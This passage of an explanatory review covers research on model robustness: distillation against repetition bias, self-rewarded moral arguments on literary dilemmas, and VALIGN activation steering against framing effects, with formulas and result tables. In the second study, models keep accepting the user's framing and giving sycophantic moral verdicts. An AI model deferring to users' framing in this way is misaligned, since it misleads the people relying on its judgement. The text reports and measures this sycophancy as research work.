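2. They wrote prompts in pairs. One prompt contained two contradictory tables, and the other was the same except that one of the tables appeared twice.
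3. The teacher read only the prompt without repetition and gave a probability for each answer.
4. The student read both prompts, and training moved its probabilities towards the teacher's in each case.

If $u$ is the prompt without repetition and $r$ the prompt with it, the training minimised

$$L = \lambda\, D\big(T(u)\,\|\,S(u)\big) + (1-\lambda)\, D\big(T(u)\,\|\,S(r)\big)$$

$T$ and $S$ are the teacher's and student's answer probabilities. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. The first term keeps the student's ordinary answers where they were, and the second penalises the student for changing its answer because of repetition.

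Suppose the teacher gives two birth dates probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The student matches this on the plain prompt, but gives 0.3 and 0.7 when the second date's table appears twice. The first term is then zero, and the divergence in the second is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.7), or about 0.19. With $\lambda$ at 0.2, the loss is about 0.15. (The paper's appendix gives $\lambda$ as 200, presumably by mistake, since the second term would then reward the student for being swayed.)

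The training prompts credited the tables to newspapers and private individuals. The test used new invented people, places and things, with government offices and social media users as sources. The table gives averages over seven training runs, in percentage points.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for government over no source | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Shift when the unsourced table appears twice | 45.9 | 9.55 |
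| Preference for government over social media | 3.4 | 9.1 |
| Shift when the social media table appears twice | 33.2 | 7.2 |

The paper's main claim, that the method cuts repetition bias by up to 79.2% and keeps at least 72.5% of the original source preference, comes from the first two rows. Before training, a second copy of an unsourced table turned a preference of 29.6 points for the government into one of about 16 points against it. After training, a preference of about 12 points for the government remained. Against social media, the government's remaining advantage was only about 2 points.

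These results come from combining the retraining with an instruction to consider credibility, so the retraining doesn't account for all of the improvement. They do suggest that the student learned something general about repeated text, since the improvement carried over to kinds of source that weren't in its training data. But the test covered only one small model and only questions of fact. The researchers point out that a program could simply delete the duplicate tables in their setting. Copies are harder to recognise in real search results, and the researchers say they don't know whether the method would work in more realistic settings.

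If the method did carry over, it could help with the facts of a case like Marta's, but not with what she owes her neighbours.

### Rewarding a model for its own moral arguments

A more ambitious idea is that a model with better arguments will also make better judgements. *Consistency Is Not Validity*, a Google DeepMind study, tested this with 156 dilemmas from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A logic program checked that a person in each dilemma could fulfil either of two duties but not both.

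A small Gemma 4 model wrote eight answers to each dilemma from the viewpoint of an assigned ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. The same model then compared the answers in pairs, in both orders, and training made it more likely to write answers like the winners. No one told the model which verdict was right.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places (ambiguous dilemmas) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
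| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Clears both narrators of the same conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing, by the model's own scoring | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Accepts the user's framing, by a larger model's scoring | 54.3% | 58.6% |
| Picks the intended moral of a fable from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive. Its arguments used "must" and "should" more often and "because" and "though" less often. But moral sycophancy, measured with the pairs from ELEPHANT, stayed about the same. It fell by 1.3 points, which is less than the difference of about four points between this training run and two variants of it.

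The evidence that the model's judgement became worse is weaker. The two scorers disagree so much about what counts as accepting a user's framing that only the direction of the change means much. Finding the moral of a fable also partly tests reading comprehension. The researchers trained only one small model, once for each version of the method, although in all three runs it became steadier without becoming less sycophantic.

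They suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts will use whatever premise is most readily available, which is usually the user's account. They haven't tested this, but another of their results fits it. They showed the original model four worked examples before each question instead of retraining it. With examples chosen to discourage sycophancy and sensitivity to order, swapping the options changed only 2.1% of verdicts, and sycophancy fell to 26.8%. With random examples, the figures were 4.3% and 48.8%. Even random examples therefore made the model's verdicts steadier, but only the chosen ones made it less sycophantic. Both sets made the model accept users' framing much more often by its own scoring (29.0% and 81.4%).

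The steadiness also didn't extend to other tasks. When the retrained model had to choose the better of two arguments, swapping their order changed its choice 38.5% of the time, up from 29.9% before training. It seems to have learned to answer dilemmas firmly without becoming less sensitive to order in general.

A little arithmetic shows why consistency isn't correctness. Suppose each dilemma has exactly one right answer out of two, and a model judges it once with the options in each order. If its verdict flips, it is right exactly once. Let $f$ be the share of dilemmas that flip, and $c$ the share of steady verdicts that are right. Then

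$$\text{accuracy} = (1-f)\,c + \frac{f}{2}$$

When $f$ falls from 14.3% to 6.6%, the highest possible accuracy rises from about 93% to 97%, and the lowest possible falls from about 7% to 3%. If 70% of steady verdicts are right both before and after, accuracy rises by only about 1.5 points. A model that always sided with the narrator would never change its verdict when the options swapped places, but it would be right only as often as narrators are.

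### Anchoring a model to its stated values

In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce framing effects by changing a model's activations while it processes text. They first built a benchmark of 24,070 decisions from moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles. They used language models to rewrite these in three ways. One stressed a value, such as security, that favoured the option the tested model had not chosen. Another described one option's consequences as immediate and the other's as distant, and the third described one option more vividly.

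The researchers also measured how often ordinary paraphrases changed the answer, a stricter baseline than rerunning the same prompt. The table shows the results for moral dilemmas, with the paraphrase flip rate in brackets.

| Model | Stressing a value | Changing the time frame | Adding vividness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.0% (14.3%) | 11.5% (15.5%) | 12.9% (12.7%) |
| Mistral 7B | 33.4% (12.4%) | 9.9% (13.2%) | 9.6% (8.8%) |
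| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.6% (13.1%) | 26.1% (13.3%) | 12.5% (9.2%) |

Only stressing a value had a clear effect on all three models. Some of that effect may come from altered facts. In one example, someone could sacrifice a child to prevent a disaster that "might extinguish human civilization". In the rewritten version, the disaster is "certain and absolute" and the sacrifice is a "singular, guaranteed path" to survival. The sacrifice would also work in the original, but the disaster might not end civilisation. The benchmark's automated checker still gave this rewrite full marks, including for preserving the facts.

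Their remedy, VALIGN, has three steps. First, the researchers ask the model which values guide its decisions, and extract from its activations a direction $w$ that represents its answer. Next, they compare its activations for plain and framed versions of the same cases, and find the four directions $v_1, \dots, v_4$ that vary most with vividness and time frame. Finally, whenever the model faces a new decision, they add an instruction to step back and rely on its core values, add a multiple of $w$ to the activations $h$, and remove whatever lies along the four directions:

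$$h^* = h + \alpha w, \qquad h' = h^* - \sum_{i=1}^{4} (h^* \cdot v_i)\, v_i$$

If the activations were two numbers, (3, 4), and vividness affected only the first, setting that number to zero would leave (0, 4) no matter how vivid the story was.

| Model | All framings, before | All framings, after | Stressing a value, before | Stressing a value, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6% | 13.2% | 39.9% | 12.8% |
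| Mistral 7B | 21.9% | 18.2% | 36.3% | 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.3% | 21.1% | 47.2% | 32.5% |

These flip rates combine all four kinds of decision, so the improvement on moral dilemmas alone could be larger or smaller. The method helped Llama a lot but Mistral only a little.

When Hwang and colleagues told the models to evaluate objectively, flip rates rose to between 51% and 53%, about the rate at which two unrelated coin tosses would disagree. The researchers note that such prompts also changed the models' answers to the plain versions, so the instruction may have disrupted the answers in general rather than strengthened the effect of framing.

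A different instruction, to rely on values, worked better when it was in the system prompt. Without any change to the activations, it reduced flips by 7.8 points in Llama, 0.9 in Mistral and 10.3 in Qwen. The full method reduced them by 15.4, 3.7 and 11.2 points respectively, so the instruction alone accounted for nearly all of the reduction in Qwen.

The researchers also tested the method on Llama, leaving out one part at a time. Without the removal step, flips caused by the time frame rose to 45.6%, above the 30.2% for the untreated model. The removal step therefore partly repairs damage from adding the value direction. Leaving out the value direction made almost no difference to flips caused by time frame or vividness, but flips caused by stressed values rose from 12.8% to 28.7%. At least in this model, framing sensitivity doesn't seem to have a single cause that one correction can remove.

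### The cost of never moving

A model that ignored everything after its first impression would score perfectly on a test that counts only changed answers. Whether this is a good policy depends on how reliable the ignored information is. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and then hears an adviser's opinion on each. By keeping its answers, it gets 20 fewer right than if it always followed an adviser who is right 90 times, but 20 more than if it always followed one who is right 50 times.

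Some of these remedies may already have this kind of drawback. After Schuster and colleagues retrained Gemma, it treated the same table supplied separately by two users more like a single copy with both users named above it. They present this as an improvement, but if the second user had checked the facts independently, the model would be discounting good evidence. The chosen examples in *Consistency Is Not Validity* led the model to call 32 of 587 clear-cut cases irresolvable, compared with 5 without examples.

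Kim and Flanigan recommend that developers aim to make models update selectively rather than update less. They suggest training on cases where a model should accept a cue in one context and reject the same cue in another, depending on its content. For instance, the engineer's report that the neighbours had agreed to the new lock is a new fact that should make the verdict more lenient, but the engineer's statement that Marta did nothing wrong is only an opinion about a question outside the engineer's expertise.

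This kind of training needs someone to decide which changes are justified. That is fairly easy for the neighbours' agreement, but much harder for a professor of ethics who says that Marta acted wrongly, because philosophers disagree about whether such an opinion is evidence. Developers could begin with the easy cases and test each remedy on two sets of edits, one that should change the verdict and one that shouldn't. Suppose a remedy cuts unjustified changes from 20% to 10%. If justified changes stay at 70%, the model has become better at distinguishing the two kinds of edit. If they also fall by half, to 35%, it has only become less likely to change its verdict, whatever the edit.
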